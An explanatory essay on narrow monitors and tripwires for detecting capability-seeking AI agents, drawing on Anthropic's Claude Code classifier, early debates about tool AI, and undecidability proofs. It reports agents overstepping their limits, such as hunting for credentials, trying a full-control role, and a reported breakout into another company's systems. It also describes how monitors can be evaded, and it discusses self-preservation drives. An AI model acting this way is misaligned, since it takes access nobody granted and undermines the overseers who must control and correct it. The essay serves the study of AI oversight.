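# Narrow monitors for detecting and blocking capability-seeking AI systems

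## What is a narrow monitor, and what would it look for?

A narrow monitor is a program built only to watch another AI system and judge whether its behaviour is acceptable. The watched system is usually general, meaning it can pursue many kinds of task, mostly by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or other programs. It is called an agent when it works through a task over many steps. The monitor checks each of the agent's actions, and when something looks wrong it either stops the action or alerts the people who assign the agent's work and decide what it may access. Researchers discussed such arrangements years before capable agents existed, and at least one is now in everyday use.

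That one runs inside Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside its own project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go first to a separate program called a classifier, which compares each action with what the user asked for and blocks or allows it. Users can list trusted domains and services for the classifier, so people still write the policy. After repeated blocks, the decision goes back to a person.

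The hope behind this proposal is that simple monitors can detect a powerful AI system trying to gain access or resources that nobody gave it, early enough for people to stop it. That is a more ambitious goal than making a coding tool safer.

### What "narrow" means

"Narrow" can describe what a monitor is for, how capable it is, or whether it has goals of its own. A narrow monitor has a single purpose by definition, but it may be at least as capable as the system it watches and may have goals of its own, although the word suggests otherwise.

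A monitor can have a single purpose without having low ability. Anthropic's classifier runs on Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model that could do a fair amount of the agent's work if asked. Only the classifier's instructions and restricted output make it narrow. A plain list of permitted network addresses has one purpose, almost no ability and no goals, and it does its small job more dependably than any language model because it matches addresses without error. A monitor could also have low ability but several purposes, such as an old, weak chatbot that a company uses for monitoring in between its other jobs.

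It is harder to check whether a monitor has goals. A program that gives one verdict per action and doesn't plan has no goals in any sense that matters. But a single-purpose monitor could also be an agent with tools, a memory and standing instructions to prevent breaches, and that agent would have a goal.

### The data task

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to read last quarter's sales from one database, total them by region and save a summary in a shared folder. The agent is allowed to read that database, write to that folder and connect to two listed addresses. Partway through, it asks for administrator rights on the database server. It then connects to an address not on the list and copies a password it found in a configuration file.

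All three acts are capability-seeking, which means that the system tries to gain access, credentials, computing power, copies of itself or new abilities beyond those granted for the task. The definition leaves out motive. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses a similar but broader definition, in which any action aimed at a resource outside the permitted set is an out-of-scope attempt "regardless of intent". Leaving out motive helps because a monitor can compare an act with a list of permissions much more easily than it can work out an agent's motive.

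An agent has escaped when its operators can no longer reliably stop it or undo what it does. This agent has not escaped, because the retailer's staff can still end the process, cut the connection and change the password. They could not reliably stop it if it had used administrator rights to start copies of itself on machines they did not know about.

Other bodies set slightly different thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describes a state where the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes, which is close to the meaning of escape given here. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI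 Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a higher threshold, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

Bouke's own term, "scope escape", is much broader and covers any action that takes effect outside the permitted set, even if an operator could halt the agent a second later. Of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, 20 had such an effect, including the breakout disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. That count is evidence that agents cross their limits, but it doesn't measure how many systems nobody could stop.

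### Why access is the warning sign

A monitor could look for many things, such as lies, strange reasoning or sabotage. The argument for looking at access and resources is that any goal requires them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument with a chess-playing robot. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so a robot that picks whatever action best serves its chess will try to stay on. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) points out that having more resources also helps with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes the robot breaking into computers for processing power and robbing banks to pay for chess tutors. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) adds copies and better algorithms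 to the list, since both mean more or better chess. Omohundro's drives, except for staying switched on and keeping the same goal, are roughly what counts as capability-seeking.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using spare resources to check its count. Similarly, the retailer's agent could seek wider access to make sure its totals are right.

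*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that values each option by the best expected result it could still reach after taking it. Write L(A) for everything the agent could still bring about after option A, and L(B) for the same after option B. Suppose option B gives the agent extra access without ruling out any outcome, so that L(B) contains all of L(A) and something more. Then the best result in L(B) is at least as good as the best in L(A), whatever the agent's goal.

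Real choices are rarely that simple. Asking for administrator rights takes time, and staff may refuse or look more closely at the system. If one option provides a second database and another a faster processor, each makes possible some things the other doesn't, and which counts as more power depends on the goal. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options, and concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

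Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test Bostrom's list, and the results supported only part of it. Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires leans towards preserving them, but Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent aims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

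The experimental evidence is also thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality rather than an estimate of probability. Their evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the agents behind most of the incidents in Bouke's audit.

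These objections matter a great deal for predicting whether most advanced systems will seek power, but less for designing a monitor. The designer only needs to assume that a system that escapes, whatever its reasons, will usually have to gain something it lacked first. This assumption fails when the operators have already given the system everything it needs to escape. A monitor for capability-seeking would have little to detect in an agent that starts work with administrator rights and an open internet connection, because the agent has little more to gain.

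Bostrom warned that the argument predicts an agent's aims but not the particular steps it will take, and that an intelligent agent may choose steps nobody foresaw. A fixed list of forbidden actions will therefore be incomplete. Omohundro applied the argument to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria, so it also covers monitors that pursue goals. The best reason for wanting monitors without goals is that a monitor pursuing the goal of preventing breaches could do so better with more access, and would then need monitoring itself.

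### The same request can be innocent

Access is an unreliable warning sign because legitimate work requires it too. Each act in the data task has an ordinary explanation.

| What the agent does | Honest explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for administrator rights | Nobody remembered to grant access to one of the sales tables | It could create accounts and alter the logs |
| Connects to an unlisted address | It needs exchange rates to convert overseas sales | It is sending customer records out |
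| Copies a password it found | Its own login has expired and this looks like the replacement | It is keeping a way back in for later |

Anthropic has seen behavior similar to all three in its own staff's sessions. One agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full control of the account. A third failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped the second and third, and Anthropic built it to block searches like the first.

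A system need not be hostile to do any of this. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: too much eagerness to finish the job, an honest mistake, hidden instructions planted in something it read, or a goal of its own. It tuned the classifier to the first two, of which it had examples from its own testing, and wrote that it did not see the last in practice. An over-eager agent is a mild example of Omohundro's argument, since it seeks the password to help with its task.

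Whether an act is routine or a breach often depends on a fact outside the act itself. Sending code to the team's private repository is normal work, but using the same command to send it to a public one is a leak. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For instance, a user had told the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as consent to overwrite the change's history. A monitor for the data task would face the same problem. It could easily identify administrator rights as powerful, but it would also need information about what the retailer meant to allow.

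### What a monitor can do about it

A monitor can respond in four ways. It can record the act for someone to read later. It can raise a permission prompt, which is a request for a person or a reviewing program to approve an action before it runs. It can block the action and let the agent carry on. Or it can trigger quarantine, which isolates the agent, its files or its credentials so that the agent can do nothing further while people examine it. A tripwire is a monitor that automatically halts a system when a predefined sign of danger appears. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wanted every environment for testing advanced AI to have tripwires that the AI could not remove or inspect in detail.

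Bouke's model shows how far apart these responses are. At each attempt an agent has some chance *s* of finishing the task, *g* of giving up, *e* of taking an action that has an effect out of bounds, and *d* of a monitor ending the run. If those chances stay constant and the agent may keep trying, the probability that it ends up out of bounds is

*e* / (*e* + *s* + *g* + *d*).

In an invented example, the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, so *s* and *g* are zero, and *e* is 1 in 100. If the monitor only records, *d* is zero and the agent is certain to cross the line eventually. Blocking half of the out-of-bounds attempts halves *e*, but the agent is still certain to cross and takes twice as long on average. If the monitor instead has a 4 in 100 chance of ending the run at each attempt, the probability of crossing falls to 20%. Bouke notes that a real agent may change its behaviour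 after a block. Still, a block that misses some attempts only delays an agent that can retry without limit. To account for this, Anthropic's design stops the agent after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, and a person takes over. If no person is available, the program shuts down.

The three cases also differ in how quickly the retailer must act. It can take its time refusing administrator rights, because the agent doesn't have them until somebody grants them. It must block the unlisted connection before any data leaves, because nobody can retrieve the records afterward. Once the agent has copied the password, the staff must change it as well as block the agent's next action.

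### Detection and false alarms

A monitor's detection rate is the share of bad actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Judging how well it distinguishes bad actions from harmless ones requires both rates, because a monitor could catch every bad action by flagging everything, or avoid every false alarm by flagging nothing.

Anthropic published detection and false-alarm rates for its classifier, which works in two stages. A quick first pass, told to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and caught about 93% of over-eager ones. A slower second pass over the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4%, but detection fell to 83%. The harmless actions came from a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. There were only 52 over-eager actions, so the 83% reflects about nine misses and could easily be off by several percentage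 points.

Because bad actions are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose ten in every 10,000 actions are bad. The full classifier would catch about eight of them and flag about 40 harmless actions, so five in six alarms would be false. The first pass alone would catch nine but raise about 850 false alarms, and somebody would have to deal with each one.

A monitor has several chances to catch an agent that needs several forbidden steps. If it detected each step 83% of the time and its misses were independent, it would miss all three forbidden steps in the data task only about once in 200 runs. The misses probably would not be independent, because a monitor that misinterprets what the retailer allowed will tend to repeat the mistake at every step.

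## Who proposed this, and what was in dispute?

The proposal has no single inventor. Its two main parts, an automatic check on a powerful AI system and a team of people working with narrower programs, both came up in a telephone call on 10 May 2011 and the emails that followed. The call was between Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded the internet telephone service Skype, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI, and Tallinn thought well of it. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call.

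### The 2011 exchange

Tallinn wanted the institute to build safety tools, and gave tripwires as an example. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records that these would stay "under the radar" of a general AI, presumably so that it could not plan around them, and go off if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Such a tripwire needs a description of normal behaviour instead of a list of forbidden acts. It would stop the retailer's agent the first time the agent connected to an unfamiliar address, even if nobody had thought to forbid that address. It would also stop the agent when it had a legitimate reason to connect, such as looking up exchange rates.

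Karnofsky thought the work was too early and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn accepted that the timing might be wrong, but put the chance of everyone dying in an AI disaster in double digits and thought that doing nothing would be worse. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to prepare for it. Amodei said there might be a bomb, but it might look so different from what people expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. Amodei's company now runs an automatic check, the Claude Code classifier, on its own agents, although that check isn't hidden.

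Karnofsky also expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, a team of people and computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. Such teams would have far better tools for designing safeguards than anybody had in 2011, so they would probably make the institute's early work obsolete.

In the emails, Karnofsky described an AI that would work like Google Maps, predicting the results of different actions and reporting the best one. He suggested that it might be able to design weapons and cure diseases without being able to improve its own prediction method. Tallinn thought this sounded like a narrow AI that strengthened people in a few strategic fields. On 13 June he asked how powerful teams with such help could become, and whether they could "delay or block" the arrival of general AI.

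Tallinn's example for that phrase was an all-controlling world government, not a monitor. The government would use its advantage to stop anyone else from building general AI, an outcome Tallinn gave a "nontrivial but significantly below 50%" probability. The estimate is about people preventing general AI from existing, so it doesn't measure how often a program would catch a general system that is already running.

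Tallinn's reason for the low figure does apply to monitors. Tallinn argued that narrow systems would become much more powerful, but that their narrowness would leave them and their sponsors open to attacks through domains outside their competence. Tallinn added that predicting a world full of intelligent agents didn't look any easier than programming. A monitor that models database permissions but not the retailer's staff has the weakness Tallinn described. If the agent gets a password by asking an employee, every later database action may look properly authorised.

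Karnofsky replied two days later and mostly rejected the premise that the system he had in mind had to be narrow. He argued that a fully general system could still be more useful answering its owner's questions than rewriting itself, because the human ability to predict people came from millions of years of evolutionary trial and error that a machine could not repeat. He also didn't think that failing to predict individuals showed narrowness, since people can't predict a particular insect very precisely either. And he argued that a team with narrow AI could matter without conquering the world, because it could apply its tools to the safety questions and soon overtake the institute.

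This doesn't answer the objection about blind spots. A broader guard may avoid the objection, but it would no longer be the simple program that made the idea attractive.

By 24 June, Karnofsky and Tallinn had traced much of their disagreement to the Google Maps scenario. Tallinn split the scenario into three conditions: the first general AI would only report, it would have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build a different kind of AI. He gave the combination a probability of less than 10% because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, and that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. He thought the case for the institute's work was the one that relied on a long chain of doubtful assumptions.

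### Could a tool stand guard?

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. The section reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* argues for tool AI, an AI that reports answers or plans but leaves acting on them to people. Karnofsky compared the instructions that an agent and a tool would follow. Both first use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well.

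Karnofsky argued that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. The remaining program would contain no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone when it displayed its results. Unlike an AI locked in a box against its will, it would have no will to restrain. If it needed more data, it could ask for the data and explain why. Once some kinds of request had proved reliable, people could allow it to collect those kinds of data without review.

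Karnofsky was writing about how to build general AI, but his argument also suits monitors well. A tool watching the retailer's agent would take the agent's action log and permissions list as data, score each action for danger, and show the staff its reasons. It would gain nothing from wider access, so nobody would need a second monitor to watch it. Karnofsky came close to proposing monitors himself. He wrote that if the worry was that reckless people would release agents to win a race, the right response was "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs".

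Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argued that the plain-English description hid most of the difficulty. A planner can't examine every possible action, so it has to search selectively, and its answer depends on how it searches. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could beat humanity at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code, which would already make it dangerously capable.

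Displaying the answer in a form people can check is also hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but it chose the move by searching billions of positions, more than a person could follow. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. If the designers require plans that people can understand, the program has to choose its explanations by their effect on the listener, and an explanation can convince people without being true.

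These points count less against a guard than against a planner, because a guard only judges actions that something else has already chosen. Finding a 20-move solution to the cube took decades of research, but anyone can check one by turning the cube 20 times. Some of an agent's actions are similarly easy to check. For example, a simple program can recognise an attempt to copy a password file. A long piece of software written by the agent is more like the protein, because the guard and the staff may both be unable to understand its effects.

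Explanations are still a problem, because if the retailer trained its guard to raise alarms that staff agree with, the guard could learn to write persuasive alarms, whether or not they were correct.

Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form for software, arguing that human advice is usually not worth the trouble of getting it. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. In the discussion below the reply, Yudkowsky applied the same point to oversight. A person could understand any one of an operating system's memory allocations, but they happen too fast for a person to check more than a tiny fraction, so picking out the significant ones would take "an automated algorithm".

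The best-known critic of tool AI agreed that people need an automatic filter to oversee a fast system. He planned to slow down his own AI so people could monitor it, and thought that keeping parts of it understandable might be 30% of the total difficulty. He didn't suggest that the filter would be easy to build. People who see only what the filter passes on can't correct what it misses.

Karnofsky was more optimistic about making software understandable. He replied that nobody could follow a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but that users can see well enough from its route map what it predicts and why. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the entry that blended 107 algorithms to win the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Karnofsky guessed that the entry's developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

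A system administrator raised a more practical difficulty in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's full critique. The administrator would write a program to answer a question, wait until it answered reliably, and then let it act with as little human input as possible. Guards have been automated in the same way. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocks actions without asking anyone first. Tallinn had warned in 2011 that a trivial "master" program could turn a harmless predictor into a powerful agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Connecting a guard to an off-switch is a much smaller step, provided the guard can only allow or stop actions.

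### Security without judging motives

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, thought this discussion was about the wrong subject. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Wei Dai, 2012) quotes his argument that the only useful questions were about computer security. Modern encryption relies on calculations that are easy to perform and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If such calculations exist, being clever doesn't help an attacker. Szabo argued that if people could protect computers from malicious software equally well, "it doesn't matter how smart the software is or what goals it has".

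The best argument anyone made for a weak monitor uses the retailer's network gateway, which permits two addresses and refuses all others. The gateway doesn't need to be more capable than the agent, as long as it has no flaws.

Dai had once held the same view and written a widely used encryption library partly because of it. He gave two reasons for abandoning it. The first was that attackers had the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Szabo had cited a 2004 report on virus-safe computing for Windows XP, but eight years later malicious software could still easily compromise the latest operating systems. Even specialist security programs such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL had contained flaws that left the computers running them open to attack.

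Dai's second reason was that general security depends on goals after all. If an AI used a convincing but mistaken argument to persuade you to adopt its goals in place of your own, it would be hard to call you secure, even if you lived in an impregnable fortress. The AI could do the same to your robot servant, which would go on believing that it worked for you. A gateway has the same limitation. If the agent persuades an employee to add an address to the list, the gateway can work perfectly and still let the data out.

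Szabo replied briefly in the comments that computer security and law were the two most important subjects for dealing with the alleged threat. He included law because it has been tested for more than a thousand years against real people with conflicting values. He also suggested studying postconditions, which are statements that must be true when a program finishes, so that other software could ignore the output of any program that had violated one.

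For the sales task, the retailer might require that the regional totals add up to the total in the database and that the summary contain no customer names. The shared folder would reject any file that failed either check. A very simple program could run these checks without any theory of the agent's goals. The mathematical proofs that no program can judge every other program in advance don't apply to it, because it examines only what the agent has already produced. But an agent can produce a correct summary and also copy a password. The retailer would therefore need conditions on the agent's actions as well as its output, and someone would have to think of them.

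One commenter raised a similar objection to the appeal to law, pointing out that financial firms often outmanoeuvre their regulators and that it is easier to restrain someone much weaker than someone strong. The commenter thought civilian control of the armed forces was a closer comparison.

### Bostrom's tripwires

The best-known discussion of tripwires is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Danaher's summary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, lists them with three other ways of limiting what an AI can do: confining it, giving it incentives to cooperate, and restricting its intelligence or access to information. Bostrom classified tripwires by what they monitor.

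| Type | What it watches | What would set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Attempts to get out of confinement | An attempt at radio communication |
| Ability | Results of regular tests | A skill that improves unexpectedly fast or nears a danger level |
| Content | Processes inside the system | A change in how the system represents its final goals |

The monitor in the data task most resembles a behaviour tripwire. An ability tripwire could stop an agent earlier, once it became able to break into a server but before it had tried anything. However, it would also stop many agents that would never have tried to break in.

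Bostrom also suggested setting traps. If the designers believe that an AI has no interest in the internet, they can install a fake network port connected to a shutdown switch and see whether the AI uses it. Such a trap removes much of the ambiguity of ordinary monitoring, because it is hard to think of an honest reason for using a port that no task requires.

Still, Bostrom recommended tripwires only as a supplement, mainly during development. He doubted that they could contain a full superintelligence, because people could never be confident that it wouldn't find a way around a device designed by humans. He also pointed out that a tripwire's usefulness depends on how people respond to it. If developers in a hurry simply restart the system, or make a token change so that the alarm won't go off next time, the tripwire has worked as intended but made nobody safer. This second problem can arise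 without superintelligence, for example at a retailer with a weekly deadline.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, raised another doubt in *Superintelligence 13*, the group's notes on this chapter. She wrote that tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous system without providing a way to use it safely, and that someone less careful may build an unrestrained one in the meantime. She thought this might be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI could be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or could at least help people reach a more stable position.

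One member of the group proposed something very close to a narrow monitor. A "hard wired narrow AI" would hold a blacklist of forbidden subjects, including weapons, genetics and computer programming. It would scan everything the general system read, thought or said, and censor or interrupt anything on the list. Tripwires would shut the system down if it got past the censor. Another member replied that a ban on programming might be impossible to enforce, because understanding structure is probably part of being intelligent. An AI that can't know about computers also couldn't help with the retailer's database. The inventor admitted that an AI kept so ignorant would have limited use, and suggested employing it as a service robot.

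### Supervising a delegate

About a decade after the call, Tallinn returned to the subject with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. They argue that general AI won't fit the tool model. Tools have fixed controls for particular jobs, but nobody can design controls for every task a general system could do, so people will instruct it in ordinary language. To do something as complicated as running a company, it will also have to make many decisions that nobody has approved individually.

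Their alternative is a delegate, which acts on its own judgement within an assigned task and has no lasting goals outside it. It should not act when the person in charge has explicitly told it not to, even if it believes it understands that person's interests better than they do. It should leave useful things undone if they fall outside the task. By this standard, the Anthropic agent that hit a login error and searched for other credentials was a poor delegate, even if it meant to help.

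Tallinn and Ngo do not expect training alone to produce good delegates. Developers may mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour. Even if they reward the right behaviour, the system may learn a different goal that earns the same rewards during training but produces different behaviour afterwards. They conclude that people will have to monitor and evaluate delegates continuously. Such monitoring goes well beyond the 2011 tripwire, a hidden mechanism that would have detected a single serious departure from the norm.

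Tallinn and Ngo acknowledge that continuous supervision involves a trade-off between safety and autonomy. An AI that waits for human decisions will be slower than a competitor's AI that doesn't, as trading firms have already found. This is a strong reason to automate the supervision, but their definition of a delegate makes that hard to do with a simple program, because the limits of a task depend on what the person said, meant and left unsaid. Tallinn and Ngo note that many tools will not be general enough to understand instructions in ordinary language. A monitor with the same limitation could enforce a list of addresses, but it couldn't judge how much a request like the code clean-up allowed.

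### A system that wants to stop

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. People keep control of the switch and offer to use it once the AI has done some useful work. This approach avoids the need for a clever monitor by changing the system to be monitored. *Tripwire*, by plex and Dakara, lists the paper among its readings on the subject.

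The tripwire follows from the goal, because an AI that becomes able to reach the switch without permission will do so and turn itself off. If the retailer's agent had this goal and obtained administrator rights, its best move would be to end its own process. The staff would find it stopped and know that it had gained a power they never granted. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, this agent would have no reason to resist being switched off.

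A weak monitor is a simple program that watches a more capable system, so its task gets harder as the system improves. By contrast, a system whose goal is to be switched off would not be trying to evade its alarm, and should get better at setting it off as it becomes more capable. But developers would have to be sure that training had produced this goal, and Tallinn and Ngo say they can't take that for granted. The system might also try to frighten people as the quickest way to get them to switch it off, a danger that Goldstein and Robinson argue developers can overcome. Even if they are right, the alarm would detect only abilities that help the system reach the switch. For example, an agent could become very good at copying customer records without getting any closer to turning itself off.

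### A capable guard without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposes strengthening the monitor and leaving the monitored system unchanged. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both include estimates of uncertainty. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

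To act as a guard, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance fell below a limit set by people. It would not commit itself to a single explanation of what the agent was doing. In outline, it would average over the theories that fit the evidence:

*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(theory) × *P*(harm if the theory is true).

The copied password can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The guard assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the agent is replacing an expired login, in which case copying the password has a 1% chance of causing harm. It assigns the other 10% to the theory that the agent is keeping a way back in, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%, which is above the guard's limit of 5%, so it blocks the action. A guard that used only the most likely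 theory would have put the risk at 1% and allowed it.

This guard closely resembles Karnofsky's tool, with a more careful treatment of uncertainty. It is narrow only in its purpose, since Bengio has said that it must be at least as capable as the agent it watches. That would answer Tallinn's objection about blind spots, because the guard would understand people and programs as well as the agent did. But it would lose the main advantage of a simple monitor, which is that people can build one cheaply and check how it works. Yudkowsky's doubts about tools also apply, since the guard would have to predict the effects of actions that no human could verify. Tallinn's warning about the "master" program would be more serious than for a simple filter, because anyone who connected this guard to a loop that carried out its best suggestions would have a second powerful agent.

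## Can one program tell in advance that another is dangerous?

Bengio's guard would only estimate the chance of harm, so the retailer would have to accept that it is sometimes wrong. Nobody can build a guard that reads each program before it runs and always reports correctly whether the program is dangerous. The proof is short and comes from early research on computer viruses.

### A program that contradicts its inspector

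A computer virus is a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. Fred Cohen was one of the first computer scientists to study viruses formally. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered whether a detector could pick out every virus by reading its code, and proved that none could:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, *D*. It takes the code of any program and always answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
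2. Write a new program that contains *D* and, when it starts, runs *D* on its own code.
3. If *D* answers "virus", the new program does nothing more. It infects nothing, so it isn't a virus, and *D* was wrong.
4. If *D* answers "not a virus", the new program infects another file. It is a virus, so *D* was wrong again.

Adding this program to a list of exceptions doesn't fix the detector. The list turns *D* into a slightly different detector, and somebody can write another program that contradicts the new one.

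The question "Is this program a virus?" is therefore undecidable. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every possible input, and undecidable otherwise. Undecidability applies to a whole class of inputs, not to a single case. For any particular program, either "yes" or "no" is correct, and a one-line program could print the correct answer, but the difficulty is knowing which answer that is.

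Cohen also considered judging programs by their behaviour, and met the same difficulty as the retailer with the copied password. A virus uses the same system services as other programs, all of which have legitimate uses. A compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition if it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen concluded that no program could perfectly separate viral from legitimate behaviour either.

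### From viruses to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made a similar argument about AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They assumed a best case for safety, in which people have coded a perfectly reliable set of rules for preventing harm, and asked whether a program could then tell which other programs would do harm.

Their proof depends on the halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program will ever finish when it runs on a given input. Some programs never do, such as one that keeps searching for an even number that is also odd. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm-checker would be able to answer it:

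1. Suppose a checker called Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running a program *R* on data *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful act. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
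4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether *T* halts.
5. *T* and *I* could have been anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing and Church proved that no algorithm can, so Harm doesn't exist.

Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. It shows that a solution to a new problem would also solve an old one, so if the old problem is unsolvable, the new one is too. A container that ran programs only when they were harmless would have to include Harm, so a perfect container can't exist either.

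The proof works for any kind of harm. If the final act of HaltHarm is a connection to an unlisted address, the same steps prove that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever make such a connection. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines, are easy. So if the retailer checks a program before it runs, it can't be certain of the answer just by replacing a vague question about danger with a precise one about addresses.

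The paper's title goes further than its theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input and carry out at least one harmful act. No checker could then tell which inputs would lead it to do harm. But an ordinary laptop with an internet connection nearly fits this description, and people use laptops anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this. Billions of programs run without proof that they are harmless, and people are confident for practical purposes that a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about a system that learns. They may be right, but this is a judgement about AI that doesn't follow from the mathematics. The theorem rules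 out a guarantee of zero risk, but not a monitor that catches 83%, or even 99.9%, of over-eager actions.

### Refusing whatever the checker can't clear

Both proofs concern a checker that always finishes, never raises a false alarm and never misses a dangerous program. Cohen saw that a usable detector could not meet all of these conditions, and suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses.

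A cautious checker never clears a dangerous program, but it may refuse a harmless one. For example, the retailer's checker could accept a script only if every network address in it is written out in full and appears on the list, and the script contains no instruction that could fetch an address from elsewhere or start another program. No script that passes will connect to an unlisted address. But the checker will also refuse a harmless script that reads the address of the exchange-rate service from a settings file. It could also refuse Cohen's contradictory program without working out what that program would do.

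Better engineering can reduce false alarms but can't eliminate them. A cautious checker must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly refused only a finite number, adding a table of those exceptions would make it perfect, which is impossible. This matters less than it sounds, because the retailer cares about how many *useful* programs the checker refuses. Programmers can write scripts in the plain style the checker accepts, and so can an agent that knows the rules.

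Individual cases can still be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most marks on a tape before stopping. The record holder among programs with five working states, found by two researchers in 1989, writes 4,098 marks and takes 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, about 40 other five-state programs had not been proved to run forever, so one of them might still have beaten the record. In 2024, an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that the 1989 program was the winner. People can sometimes answer particular cases of an undecidable question, but this one took 35 years, even though the programs are small enough to write on an index card.

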